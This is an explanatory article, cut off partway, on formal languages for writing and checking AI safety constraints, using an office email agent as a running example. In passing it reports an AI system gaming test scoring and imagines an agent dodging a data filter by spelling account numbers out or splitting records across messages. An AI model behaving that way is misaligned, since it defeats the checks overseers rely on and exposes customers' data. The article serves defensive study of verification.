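# Formal specification languages for AI safety constraints, and whether the constraints can be falsified

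## What a formal safety constraint is and what it means to falsify one

A formal safety constraint is a rule about what an AI system may do or bring about, written in a notation with a fixed grammar and an exact meaning. Because the meaning is exact, a person or a program can work out from a record of what the system did whether it broke the rule, and two people using the same record should reach the same answer. Engineers have used such rules for decades on computer chips, aircraft controllers and security software, in a field called formal methods. AI systems are a harder case, mainly because the things people most want to rule out, such as harm or deception, are difficult to define, and because these systems act in surroundings that nobody has fully described.

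"Falsify" has two meanings here. Philosophers of science call a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. Engineers use "falsification" to mean an automated search for a run in which a system breaks its rule.

### An office assistant and five constraints

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer database and its email. The agent reads records, drafts messages and sends them, and it can submit a message to a member of staff, the approver, who accepts or refuses it. The *system* is whatever the rules apply to. Here it consists of the language model, the program through which the model uses its tools, the mail gateway and the queue where approval requests wait. Where to draw the system's boundary is a choice. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, that an external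 filter on a language model can count either as part of the system or as a control around it. This choice matters a lot for the company's agent, because a claim about the language model alone is much harder to establish than a claim about the model together with a gateway that can hold messages back.

Each run of the system leaves a *trace*, the recorded sequence of its states or events. A short one might go: the agent reads the record of customer 4417, drafts a message to an outside accountant, requests approval, receives it and sends the message. A *predicate* is a basic statement that is true or false of a state or event, such as "this email goes outside the company". A *constraint* combines predicates into a rule, and a *specification* is the set of constraints for one system along with the definitions they rely on. The office assistant has five:

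- C1: No email with customer data leaves the company unless an approver has approved that message first.
- C2: What leaves the company does not depend on customer records.
- C3: Every approval request eventually gets an answer.
- C4: The chance of a leak is at most 1 in 10,000 per task.
- C5: No customer ends up worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

Checking these constraints takes quite different evidence, even though they look alike. One trace is enough to show a breach of C1. Checking C2 requires comparing two runs that differ only in a customer's record, to see whether the outgoing mail changes. C3 sets no deadline. C4 is about frequency over many tasks, so a single leak does not contradict it. C5 compares what happened with something that did not happen, which no log contains.

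Taken literally, C2 also forbids the approved emails that C1 allows, because an approved email about a customer's invoice depends on that customer's record. The company would have to exempt approved emails from C2 or stop sending them. Such conflicts are easy to miss when rules are stated in plain words, and finding them early is one of the better reasons to write rules exactly.

C5 needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. C4 needs one too if the company wants to calculate the chance of a leak rather than estimate it from past runs. A *verifier* is a tool or procedure that takes the system, the constraint and the world model and produces either a proof that the system satisfies the constraint or a numerical bound on the probability that it does.

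### Policies and reward functions

AI companies already publish rules for their systems, and some of these are called "specifications" even though they are written in ordinary language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes publishing model "specifications" or "constitutions" as an emerging best practice for developers, and cites those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the office has a similar policy: "Do not share customer information externally without permission." A sensible employee can follow it, but it leaves unclear whether a monthly sales total counts as customer information, or whether permission for a draft still holds after the agent has changed two lines of it. Whoever applies the policy has to decide, and if a language model applies it, the answer depends on what that model has learned. C1 settles the question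 about the edited draft, since the approval has to be for *that message*. A formal version of the policy would also have to settle whether the sales total counts, in its definition of "customer data", before anyone could run the check.

People can settle a question in advance and get it wrong. A policy has an advantage here because a reader who understands its purpose can extend it to a case its writers never imagined. Casper and Mindermann give two reasons why the boundary of acceptable behaviour is hard to define precisely. The same laboratory protocol can serve harmless and dangerous biology, and people can split a harmful task into steps that are each innocent. Writing the rule as a formula removes neither difficulty, but it lets anyone see where the boundary is and therefore show when it is in the wrong place.

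People sometimes mistake a reward function for a specification because it is also exact. It assigns a number to what the system does at each step, and training pushes the system towards behaviour with a high total. Because the numbers are added together, gains elsewhere can offset the penalty for a leak. If the office assistant earns 1 point for each finished task and loses 100 for a leak, then a leak that lets it finish 101 extra tasks raises its total by 1 point. Under C1, that leak is a violation regardless of how many extra tasks it allows.

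*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) adds two more differences between specifications and reward functions. A specification can include properties that reward functions typically cannot express, such as counterfactuals and comparisons between runs. C2 and C5 are examples. A specification must also have a level at which the system has fully satisfied it, which "make customers as happy as possible" lacks. The paper requires such a level because it relieves the pressure to optimise. Once the chance of a leak is under 1 in 10,000, lowering it further does not satisfy C4 any better, whereas a system that maximises an unbounded score always has a higher score to pursue. The paper also counts bounded reward functions as specifications, so the boundary is less sharp than these differences suggest.

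Constraints and reward functions share a weakness, which is that a system can satisfy them as written without doing what its developers intended. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs, compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. Casper and Mindermann report a documented case in which an AI system looked for flaws in the scoring of its programming work and then found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. A constraint can fail in the same way if developers train a system against it. For example, if a filter recognises customer data by its account numbers, and training penalises only what the filter catches, an agent can avoid the penalty by spelling the numbers out in words. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, because a proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system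 optimises for the proxy.

### Three questions inside "can it be falsified?"

When someone asks whether C1 can be falsified, they may have any of these in mind:

- Does this particular run break C1?
- Could any observation refute the claim that the system always satisfies C1?
- Could anything show that C1 misstates the risk the company is worried about?

To judge a run, a checker finds every event in its trace in which an email with customer data goes outside the company, then looks earlier in the trace for an approval of the same message. A send with no such approval breaks C1. The check is mechanical, provided the trace is complete and the predicates have definite answers. If the log records approvals by customer and not by message, nobody can do the check.

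The claim that the assistant *always* satisfies C1 covers runs that nobody has seen, so one unapproved email refutes it, but ten thousand runs without one do not prove it. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that evaluators tested ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Casper and Mindermann report that a more recent large competition turned up over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production AI systems. Those attacks beat general guardrails, not formal constraints, but the inference from testing is the same, and in these cases a developer's failure to find a violation was weak evidence that there was none.

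A single run is not enough to refute the claim that the system satisfies any of the other constraints. Refuting the claim for C2 requires at least two runs, for C4 it requires statistics, and for C5 it requires a world model that people trust. No finite record can refute the claim for C3, which computer scientists call a liveness property, because the answer might still arrive after the record ends.

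Suppose the agent never sends an unapproved email containing customer data, and a verifier has proved this. The agent could still leak data by putting a customer's home address into a calendar invitation to an outside supplier, which satisfies C1 because C1 covers only email. It could also spread one record over five messages, none of which contains enough to count as "customer data" under the definition. C1 also forbids some harmless behavior. An unapproved reply that quotes a customer's own order back to that customer would violate C1 but probably harm nobody. These cases don't refute the proof about the system, but they are evidence that C1 doesn't state the risk accurately.

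No program can decide this last matter alone, because it depends on what people at the company meant and feared, which the formula does not contain. Engineers call this work *validation*, as distinct from *verification*. In their glossary, Tegmark and colleagues give the validation question as "did I build the right system?" and the verification question as "did I build the system right?" They note that people usually aim red-teaming, the deliberate hunt for failures, at a finished system, and they suggest aiming it at the specification too. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems could help by generating cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. People can often judge a concrete case even when they can't make sense of a page of logic.

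"Falsified" is ambiguous, so when a vendor says that nobody has falsified its safety specification, a customer should want to know whether the vendor means that no logged run violated it, that a serious search found no violation, or that nobody has found a harm the specification doesn't cover.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Much of the current interest in formal constraints for AI goes back to a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They want developers of safety-critical AI to demonstrate safety with quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4 per cent per decade.

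On their definition, a "guaranteed safe" system comes with a guarantee based on three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. (They use "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements of correct behaviour, and not in the narrower technical sense that excludes rules like C3.) The verifier uses the world model to work out the consequences of the AI system or its proposed output, and checks them against the specification. The result may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does. Where neither is available, they accept an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. The scheme does not depend on how the AI works internally.

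In the office example, C1 to C5 would be the specification. The world model would have to describe what happens after a message is sent, including who reads it and what they do next. Without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between the system's inputs and outputs. C1 is nearly such a relation, but C5 is about outcomes, so the verifier could not check it.

The guarantee therefore holds relative to the world model and no further. The definition asks that the model cover all future effects that bear on the specification, and err on the side of caution where that is feasible. A small calculation in the paper makes clear how much depends on this. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, over $n$ steps. Then a system that provably satisfies its specification in the model should satisfy it in the real world with probability at least

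$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, that comes to about 0.905. By the same calculation for C4, with a task of 20 steps, even a flawless proof that the agent never leaks would support the figure of 1 in 10,000 only if the model's error rate were below about 1 in 200,000 per step. The true chance of a leak may be much lower, since most modelling errors lead to no leak, but the proof would not establish that.

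Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that an office full of people, let alone an economy, is too complicated to model so well. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world is regular enough to model.

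The point about open assumptions seems right. The one about dangerous plans is weaker than it looks, because an agent might predict people well in ways nobody can interpret, while an auditor needs a model that people can inspect. The paper expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. It proposes instead that the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check every one. In the office example, the verifier would have to prove that C5 holds however recipients respond to the agent's emails, and probably few useful emails would pass.

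### What official assessments have concluded

Tegmark and colleagues judged in 2025 that, with current models and methods, this family of techniques cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable AI systems. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark sat on the planning committee and Dalrymple was a contributor, so the judgement did not come from hostile critics.

Later assessments have not changed the 2025 judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that such proofs assume that the testing context matches deployment, that they remain untested against many types of adversary, and that nobody can yet scale them to large models. It also noted significant debate among experts about how promising the approach is. In July 2026 Casper and Mindermann repeated the 2025 judgement almost word for word and added that current methods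 are not common or practical for frontier systems. If anything, they were slightly less optimistic. The 2025 text described high-confidence assurance as a potential foundation for developing safe systems, while the 2026 text expressed hope for it in "some AI systems".

These are expert judgements, not experimental results, about the behaviour of frontier systems. Both editions of the Singapore document also list narrower targets for proof: AI-written code, the software scaffolding around a model, and measures that contain the model. The office's mail gateway is a target of this narrower kind. Dalrymple and colleagues list comparable tasks as low-hanging fruit, such as building machines that provably nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. It therefore seems achievable to prove that the gateway never releases a message flagged as customer data without a matching approval. That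 proof would not establish whether every message containing customer data gets flagged.

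## The languages in which constraints are written

Someone has to write C1 as a formula before anyone can prove that the office's mail gateway obeys it. The *grammar* of a specification language determines which strings of symbols are formulas, and its *semantics* determines which traces, or which systems, satisfy each formula. C1 requires a language that can express the order of events. The comparison of runs in C2, a deadline for C3, the probability in C4 and the "if the agent had done nothing" in C5 each require an additional feature, and each addition tends to make checking harder.

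### The order of events

Most constraint languages for agents build on *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators about time to the "not" and "and" of ordinary logic. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, use it to write safety rules for household robots in simulation. The grammar is short:

$$\varphi ::= \mathsf{true} \mid p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2 \mid \mathsf{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$$

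The bars separate the permitted forms. Here $p$ is a predicate, $\neg$ is "not" and $\wedge$ is "and". $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next event, and $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_1$ holds at every event until one at which $\varphi_2$ holds. "If ... then" ($\rightarrow$) is an abbreviation, and so are the two most used temporal operators. $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") is short for $\mathsf{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always") is short for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$. The rule that a robot must eventually turn off a stove that is on becomes $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{on}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{off})$.

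Logicians first defined LTL for infinite runs, but logs are finite. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, therefore interprets its formulas over finite traces. On a finite trace, $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds before the record ends, and $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ is false at the last event whatever $\varphi$ is, because there is no next event.

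C1 looks backwards, so it helps to add a past operator, $\mathsf{O}$ for "once", which means that something held at an earlier event. A first attempt at C1 might be

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{send}\rightarrow\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approve}).$$

This is much too weak. If an approver accepts one harmless message at nine in the morning, the agent can send anything it likes for the rest of the day without breaking the formula. The approval has to match the message, which requires a variable:

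$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall m\;\big(\mathit{send}(m)\wedge\mathit{ext}(m)\wedge\mathit{cust}(m)\rightarrow\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approve}(m)\big)$$

Read from left to right, the formula means that always ($\mathsf{G}$), for every message $m$ ($\forall m$), if the agent sends $m$, and ($\wedge$) $m$ goes outside the company, and $m$ contains customer data, then ($\rightarrow$) at some earlier point ($\mathsf{O}$) an approver approved $m$. The variable makes this a formula of *first-order* temporal logic, which goes beyond plain LTL by letting formulas refer to individual things as well as to whether a condition holds.

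The formula doesn't settle the case of the edited draft until someone defines $m$. If $m$ is a draft's identification number, an approval remains valid after any edit. If $m$ is the complete text and the list of recipients, any edit produces a new message that needs its own approval.

C3 has a similar shape but looks forwards:

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall r\;\big(\mathit{request}(r)\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{answer}(r)\big)$$

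In LTL, C3 becomes "always, for every approval request $r$, if the agent submits $r$, then eventually somebody answers $r$." On a finite trace, this is stricter than the plain-language version, because a request the agent submits one minute before the log closes counts as a violation if nobody answers it in that minute. On an endless trace, it is very lenient, because an answer after nine years satisfies it. The company probably wants a deadline, which LTL cannot express in hours or days because it has no clock.

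### Deadlines and measured quantities

*Metric temporal logic* puts a time interval on each operator. The trace now needs timestamps, and $\mathsf{F}_{[0,4]}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at some moment between zero and four hours from now. With a four-hour deadline, C3 becomes

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall r\;\big(\mathit{request}(r)\rightarrow\mathsf{F}_{[0,4]}\,\mathit{answer}(r)\big),$$

which anyone can read as before, with "within four hours" in place of "eventually".

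*Signal temporal logic* also allows predicates that compare a measured quantity with a threshold. It suits physical systems, where the quantities are speeds and distances, but an office has measurements too. If $v$ is the number of emails that left the company in the last minute, then

$$\mathsf{G}\big(v>50\rightarrow\mathsf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(v<10)\big),$$

with the interval in minutes, means that whenever outgoing mail rises above 50 a minute it must fall below 10 a minute within two minutes. Each comparison has a margin, and the margins combine into a robustness value, a number for how far a run is from breaking the formula.

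Timed rules need a reliable clock. Zhan and colleagues left them out because current household simulators do not model time and event scheduling accurately enough. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that enforces rules on AI agents, offers a deadline measured in events, which requires a response within the next $\ell$ events. This needs no clock, but an event count can be a poor measure of elapsed time, since a busy agent might log 20 events in a few seconds while an idle one might take a whole weekend.

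Neither timed logic can express C4, because a formula in either is simply true or false of one trace.

### Branching futures and probabilities

*Computation tree logic* (CTL) describes the tree of everything that could happen from a given state, where each branch is one possible run. It puts a path quantifier in front of each temporal operator: $\mathsf{A}$ for "on all paths" and $\mathsf{E}$ for "on some path". For the approval queue, the company might require

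$$\mathsf{AG}(\mathit{pending}\rightarrow\mathsf{EF}\,\mathit{answered}).$$

CTL can require that whenever a request is pending, there is some path from that point on which it is eventually answered. A queue whose staff ignore a request meets this requirement because they could still answer it, but a queue whose only approver account has vanished does not. LTL cannot make this distinction because a single run does not show what else was possible.

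Zhan and colleagues run a robot repeatedly in simulation, merge the runs into a tree, and evaluate CTL formulas on that tree. "On all paths" therefore covers only the paths that occurred in simulation, and they acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee. They could not explore every state because the number of states grows exponentially in a realistic household.

*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) replaces "all" and "some" with a bound on probability. C4 is then very compact:

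$$\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.0001}\,[\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{leak}\,]$$

The formula requires the probability ($\mathsf{P}$) that a leak eventually ($\mathsf{F}$) occurs to be at most 0.0001. It is true or false of a state, here the one in which a task begins, and its meaning depends on a model that gives the probability of each step from one state to the next.

Suppose the company's model is as follows. In 2 tasks out of 100, the agent drafts a message that would leak customer data, and the gateway's filter misses 4 such messages in 1,000. If the agent gives up whenever the gateway holds a message back, the chance of a leak is $0.02\times0.004=0.00008$ per task, and C4 holds. Now suppose that after each hold the agent tries again half the time, with a new draft that is just as bad. The chance $y$ that such a draft eventually gets out satisfies

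$$y = 0.004 + 0.996\times 0.5\times y,$$

so $y$ is about 0.008. The chance of a leak per task is then about 0.00016, and C4 fails, although neither the filter nor the first draft has got any worse. A probabilistic model checker does this calculation for a whole system by solving one equation for each state.

The difficulty is obtaining the probabilities. Zhan and colleagues considered two established probabilistic model checkers, PRISM and Storm, but rejected them because nobody has a tractable probabilistic model of a foundation model's outputs. PCTL therefore gives C4 an exact meaning for a language-model agent, but may not provide a way to calculate whether C4 holds.

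### Rules that compare runs

C2 defeats all of these languages, because only a comparison of runs can show a breach of it. Computer scientists call a rule about sets of runs a *hyperproperty*, and the best-known language for such rules, HyperLTL, extends LTL with variables that stand for whole traces:

$$\forall\pi\;\forall\pi'\;\big(\mathsf{G}(i_\pi=i_{\pi'})\rightarrow\mathsf{G}(o_\pi=o_{\pi'})\big)$$

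For any two runs $\pi$ and $\pi'$, if their inputs other than customer records ($i$) are always equal, then what leaves the company ($o$) is always equal too. The subscript shows which run a value belongs to. If the company exempts approved emails from C2, $o$ covers only unapproved emails.

Defining $i$ is harder than it looks because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Two runs on identical records can therefore produce different emails, and under the formula that difference would count as a dependence on the records. The company could include the random numbers in $i$, so that only runs with the same random numbers are compared, or it could compare the probabilities of different emails, which requires a stronger logic. Timing is also a problem, because HyperLTL compares the two runs event by event. If a longer customer record makes the agent take one extra reading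 step, the same email leaves one event later and the formula is false. An outsider who can time the emails might learn something from that delay, but the company may not care.

If a formula has only "for every run" in front, a checker can put two copies of the system side by side and examine them as one. A model with 1,000 states becomes one with up to a million pairs of states, which is manageable. Some privacy rules mix quantifiers, such as "for every run there is another run, with a different customer record, that sends the same mail", so an outsider can never work out the record. To check this rule, a program has to find a suitable partner for each run, and each further switch between "every" and "some" can add another exponential to the computation required.

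### What would have happened otherwise

C5 also involves two runs, the actual one and one in which the agent did nothing, but the second isn't just any run with the same inputs. It has to keep everything about the world the same except what follows from the agent's inaction. *Structural causal models* are the usual tool for this. Such a model has an equation for each variable, which computes it from its causes and from background circumstances $u$ that nobody controls. To ask what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, an analyst replaces the equation for the agent's action with "nothing", written $\mathrm{do}(A=\text{nothing})$, and recomputes everything downstream with the same $u$. C5 is then

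$$\forall c\;\; W_c\big(\mathrm{do}(A=a),\,u\big)\;\ge\;W_c\big(\mathrm{do}(A=\text{nothing}),\,u\big).$$

In circumstances $u$, the agent's actual behaviour $a$ leaves every customer $c$ at least as well off (measured by $W_c$) as $c$ would be if the agent did nothing.

Suppose the agent reminds a customer about an invoice and the customer pays on time. The analyst first infers the circumstances from the evidence, for instance that this customer forgets invoices without a reminder. Then the analyst sets the agent's action to "nothing" and recomputes the outcome. In the model, the customer now pays late and owes a £20 fee, so the reminder left the customer better off and C5 holds in this case.

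Even a good experiment may not show whether C5 holds without the equations. Suppose the company withholds the agent's emails from a random half of its customers, and 50 per cent of customers in each half end up in financial difficulty. The emails might make no difference to anyone, or they might keep half the customers out of difficulty and push the other half into it. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, but C5 holds in the first and fails badly in the second. The cases can be told apart only by an assumption in the model's equations about how each customer would fare with and without the emails, and no one observes both outcomes for the same customer.

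$W_c$ is also a placeholder that somebody has to define. Dalrymple and colleagues note that formally specifying a rule against harming people requires formal definitions of harm and causation. They add that neither is easy to define in general, although theoretical proposals exist for both.

### Formulas about a neural network

Researchers who verify neural networks use a different kind of language, with no time in it. They treat the network as a mathematical function and state rules about its inputs and outputs. Suppose the gateway's filter is a small network $f$ that turns two numerical features of a message into two scores, one for "customer data" ($f_1$) and one for "clean" ($f_2$). Let $x_0$ be a message that the filter correctly flags. The most common property is *robustness*, which requires that small changes to the input leave the verdict alone:

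$$\forall x\;\big(\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le 0.1\;\rightarrow\;f_1(x)>f_2(x)\big)$$

For every input $x$, if each feature of $x$ is within 0.1 of the same feature of $x_0$, then $x$ scores higher for "customer data" than for "clean".

The standard notation for giving such problems to solvers is VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a query as a list of networks and a list of assertions, and its meaning as a question: is there an input for which all the assertions are true at once? An engineer therefore writes down the violation and hopes for the answer "no". With $x_0=(0.7,\,0.3)$, the body of the query is

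```
(declare-network filter
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.8))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.4))
(assert (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
```

The first four assertions keep both features within 0.1 of their values in the original message, and the last requires that "clean" score at least as high as "customer data". If the query is unsatisfiable, the filter is robust around this message. Otherwise the solver returns an input that the filter misclassifies.

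Roy and colleagues report that version 1.0 of the query language had no formal grammar or semantics, so solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. A query also refers to a network in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics either. They therefore list what any network file format must supply, such as its number types and the function each model computes, and define the meaning of a query relative to that list. Deployed networks also round their numbers, while many solvers treat them as exact, so a "proof" can be wrong about the network that actually runs. In version 2.0, an engineer can write `real` instead of `float32`, which lets the solver ignore rounding and makes that risk explicit.

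A query can also declare two copies of the same network. An engineer could use this to check whether two inputs that differ only in the customer's name ever get different verdicts. This is a limited version of C2 that covers one component and leaves out time.

VNN-LIB is a language for solvers more than for people. Vehicle is a higher-level language that compiles into formats for verification and for training. Its tutorial on image classifiers, Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, defines what it means for a network to advise label `i` for image `x`:

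```
advises x i = forall j . j != i =>
              classifier x ! i > classifier x ! j
```

The score for `i` is greater than the score for every other label `j`. *Vehicle* (2024) emphasises that specification writers can state conditions in the units of the problem, such as metres for a car controller, rather than the rescaled numbers the network receives. This helps readers notice a wrong limit. But the underlying solvers restrict which conditions can be written. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, from an older version of the documentation, quantified variables must appear linearly, so a condition like `x * x > 2` is not allowed.

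Robustness is a weak property, because a filter that gives every message the same label, whether "customer data" or "clean", is robust around any message. More importantly, the formula has variables only for the network's inputs and outputs. It has none for the person who receives the email or what that person does with it, so its truth value is the same whether the message seriously harms a customer or goes straight to a spam folder. To infer from a stable verdict that no customer suffers harm, someone has to add a world model.

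### Policy languages for agents

People who deploy language-model agents write constraints in smaller languages and rarely use temporal logic directly. The basic events in these languages are tool calls, such as "send email" or "read record", and each rule attaches to one of those calls.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives every rule a trigger, a list of checks and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is `!is_to_family_member` (`!` means "not"), and the enforcement is `user_inspection`, which pauses the agent until the user accepts or refuses. The checks describe the bad case, so if the trigger occurs and all the checks are true, the run violates the rule and the enforcement follows. For the office, the trigger would be sending an email, and the checks would be that the email goes outside, that it contains customer data and that nobody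 has approved it. The paper's sample predicate `contains_sensitive_info` would be a natural starting point for the customer data check.

AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so a programmer has to write "nobody has approved it" as a predicate in Python. Li and colleagues say that monitors of this kind lack the memory for rules about earlier events. That seems a little harsh, since AgentSpec's formal definition of a violation gives each predicate access to the run so far. But the important part of C1 would then be inside a Python function whose correctness doesn't depend on AgentSpec's grammar or semantics.

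Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, put the order of events into the language itself. Their language, Agent-C, has the forms `Before`, `After`, `Seq` (one call follows another), `Forall` and `Exists`. With suitable tool names, C1 looks like this:

```
before(
  send_email(message = m1),
  state(is_external(m1)) == true &&
  state(has_customer_data(m1)) == true,
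  f:request_approval(message = m2),
  m1 == m2 && output(f) == "approved"
)
```

Before the agent calls `send_email` with a message `m1` that is external and contains customer data, it must have called `request_approval` with a message `m2` such that `m1` and `m2` are the same and the output was "approved". The `state` expressions call read-only functions that the tools' developers provide. Kamath and colleagues define the meaning of each form by translating it into first-order logic. For this rule, with $T_t$ for the tool that the agent calls at step $t$, $m_t$ for the message and $y_t$ for the output, the translation is

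$$\forall t\,\Big(T_t=\mathit{send}\wedge\mathit{ext}(m_t)\wedge\mathit{cust}(m_t)\;\rightarrow\;\exists t'\,\big(t'<t\wedge T_{t'}=\mathit{request}\wedge m_{t'}=m_t\wedge y_{t'}=\text{approved}\big)\Big).$$

This is the earlier formula for C1 with the temporal operators spelled out. "Always" becomes "for every step $t$", and "once" becomes "there is an earlier step $t'$".

The rule works only if `request_approval` waits for the approver and returns the decision. If it returns "pending" and the decision arrives later in the queue, the rule blocks every email, and the rule's author should instead use a `state` expression that checks the queue. Agent-C can express only part of C3. An `After` rule can require a later tool call, but it cannot refer to that call's output, because the output does not exist yet when the rule applies. Agent-C can therefore make the agent check the queue again, but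 it can't require that the queue contain an answer.

VIGIL has six ready-made forms, including absence, precedence ("only after") and response ("must be followed by"). A *pattern* picks out events by their action, arguments, output or success, and a variable ties two patterns to the same value. C1 is a precedence:

$$\mathsf{prec}\big(\psi_{\mathit{send}}\wedge(\mathit{message}=x),\;\;\psi_{\mathit{approve}}\wedge(\mathit{message}=x)\big)$$

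An event that sends message $x$ is allowed only after an event that approves the same $x$. $\psi_{\mathit{send}}$ has to pick out external emails that contain customer data, but the language offers little for this beyond sets of values and text patterns. An author can look for strings formatted like account numbers, but not for "customer data" in any richer sense unless another tool has already labelled the message. The six forms can test whether two events share a value but not whether their values differ, so they cannot require the approver to be someone other than the person who asked for the email.

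### The price of expressiveness

How hard a formula is to check depends on the question as well as the language. The easiest question is whether one finished log satisfies the formula. To check this, VIGIL replaces "for every event" with a long "and" over the events in the log, and "for some earlier event" with a long "or". For a log of 200 events, C1 becomes 200 conditions with at most 199 alternatives each. No quantifiers remain, and a solver can always decide the result.

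Establishing that *every* run of a system satisfies the formula is harder. A model built from 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states. For LTL, the running time of standard methods grows linearly with the number of states and exponentially with the length of the formula. Formulas are usually short, so in practice the main difficulty is the number of states.

A third question is whether any run could satisfy a set of formulas, which an author would check to find contradictions in a specification. For some languages this question is *undecidable*, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every formula in finite time. First-order logic is undecidable in general, so first-order temporal logic is too. Metric temporal logic is undecidable over continuous time if formulas can demand exact delays ("exactly four hours later"), but becomes decidable if exact delays are banned.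 HyperLTL is undecidable once formulas can contain "for every run there is a run". Even when a program can answer, it may miss a conflict that matters in practice. C1 and the original C2 conflict in practice, but they would pass a consistency check because an agent that never sends anything satisfies both. To expose the conflict, the company would have to add a rule that approved invoices must be sent.

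Even in an undecidable language, individual formulas can be easy to decide, so designers can keep a rich language and accept that the solver will sometimes fail. Agent-C seems to be an example. Before each tool call, it uses a solver to check whether some continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. Its formulas may multiply whole numbers, and no complete decision procedure exists for such formulas. Agent-C discards the call unless the solver confirms that a valid continuation exists. A solver failure can therefore block a harmless call but does not let a forbidden one through. This is the right trade-off for C1, although a company that depends on the agent might sometimes disagree.

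| Language | Example from the office | What it adds | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL on finite traces, with variables | C1: each customer-data email has an earlier approval | Order of events, matched by message | Low for one log; exponential in the formula for all runs of a finite model without variables; undecidable in general with them |
| Metric and signal temporal logic | C3 with a four-hour deadline | Clock time and measured quantities | Low for one log; undecidable over continuous time with exact delays |
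| CTL | A pending request can always still get an answer | What could happen, as well as what did | Proportional to the number of states, which is often enormous |
| PCTL | C4: leak probability at most 0.0001 | Bounds on probability | One equation per state, and someone must know the probabilities |
| HyperLTL | C2: outgoing mail does not depend on records | Comparison of whole runs | Pairs of states for "every run"; another exponential for each switch to "some run" |
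| Structural causal models | C5: nobody worse off than under inaction | What would have happened otherwise | Two evaluations if the circumstances are known; exponential in the worst case if not |
| VNN-LIB and Vehicle | The filter's verdict survives small changes | Direct statements about a neural network | Exponential in the worst case, even for simple networks |
| AgentSpec | Pause before an unapproved external email | A built-in response to each violation | Low, plus whatever the Python predicates cost |
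| Agent-C | C1 as a `before` rule | Order and tool state, checked before each call | A solver query per proposed call, which may get no answer |
| VIGIL | C1 as a precedence | Shared values across events in one log | One solver query per rule, always decidable |

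## Tying the words of a constraint to the world

The formula for C1 contains the predicates $\mathit{send}(m)$, $\mathit{ext}(m)$, $\mathit{cust}(m)$ and $\mathit{approve}(m)$. Temporal logic determines how the truth of the formula depends on theirs, but not whether a given email contains customer data. Someone has to supply a procedure that takes a message and returns "yes" or "no", and C1 is only as exact as that procedure.

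### Four ways to define a predicate

The simplest procedure reads a field in a log. For $\mathit{ext}(m)$, the gateway can compare the recipient's email domain with the company's own. Whoever designed the log decided the borderline cases, perhaps without noticing. An employee's private address counts as external, and an internal mailing list counts as internal even if it has one outside subscriber. For $\mathit{cust}(m)$, the database could label every file it exports "customer", and the gateway could check for the label. The gateway would miss anything the agent retypes into the body of an email, and it would flag a blank form from the customer folder.

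A sensor threshold compares a measurement with a limit, as in "the robot is less than two metres from a person". Whoever sets the limit decides the borderline cases. Errors come from the instrument, and engineers often know how large they can be. If a distance sensor is accurate to 10 centimetres, an alarm at any reading below 2.1 metres catches every true distance below 2 metres. No sensor detects customer data, but a program can count how many fields of a customer's record appear in a message and flag the message at two or more. This rule misses an account number that appears alone, and it flags a message containing "John Smith" and "London" even if the message is about someone other than the customer.

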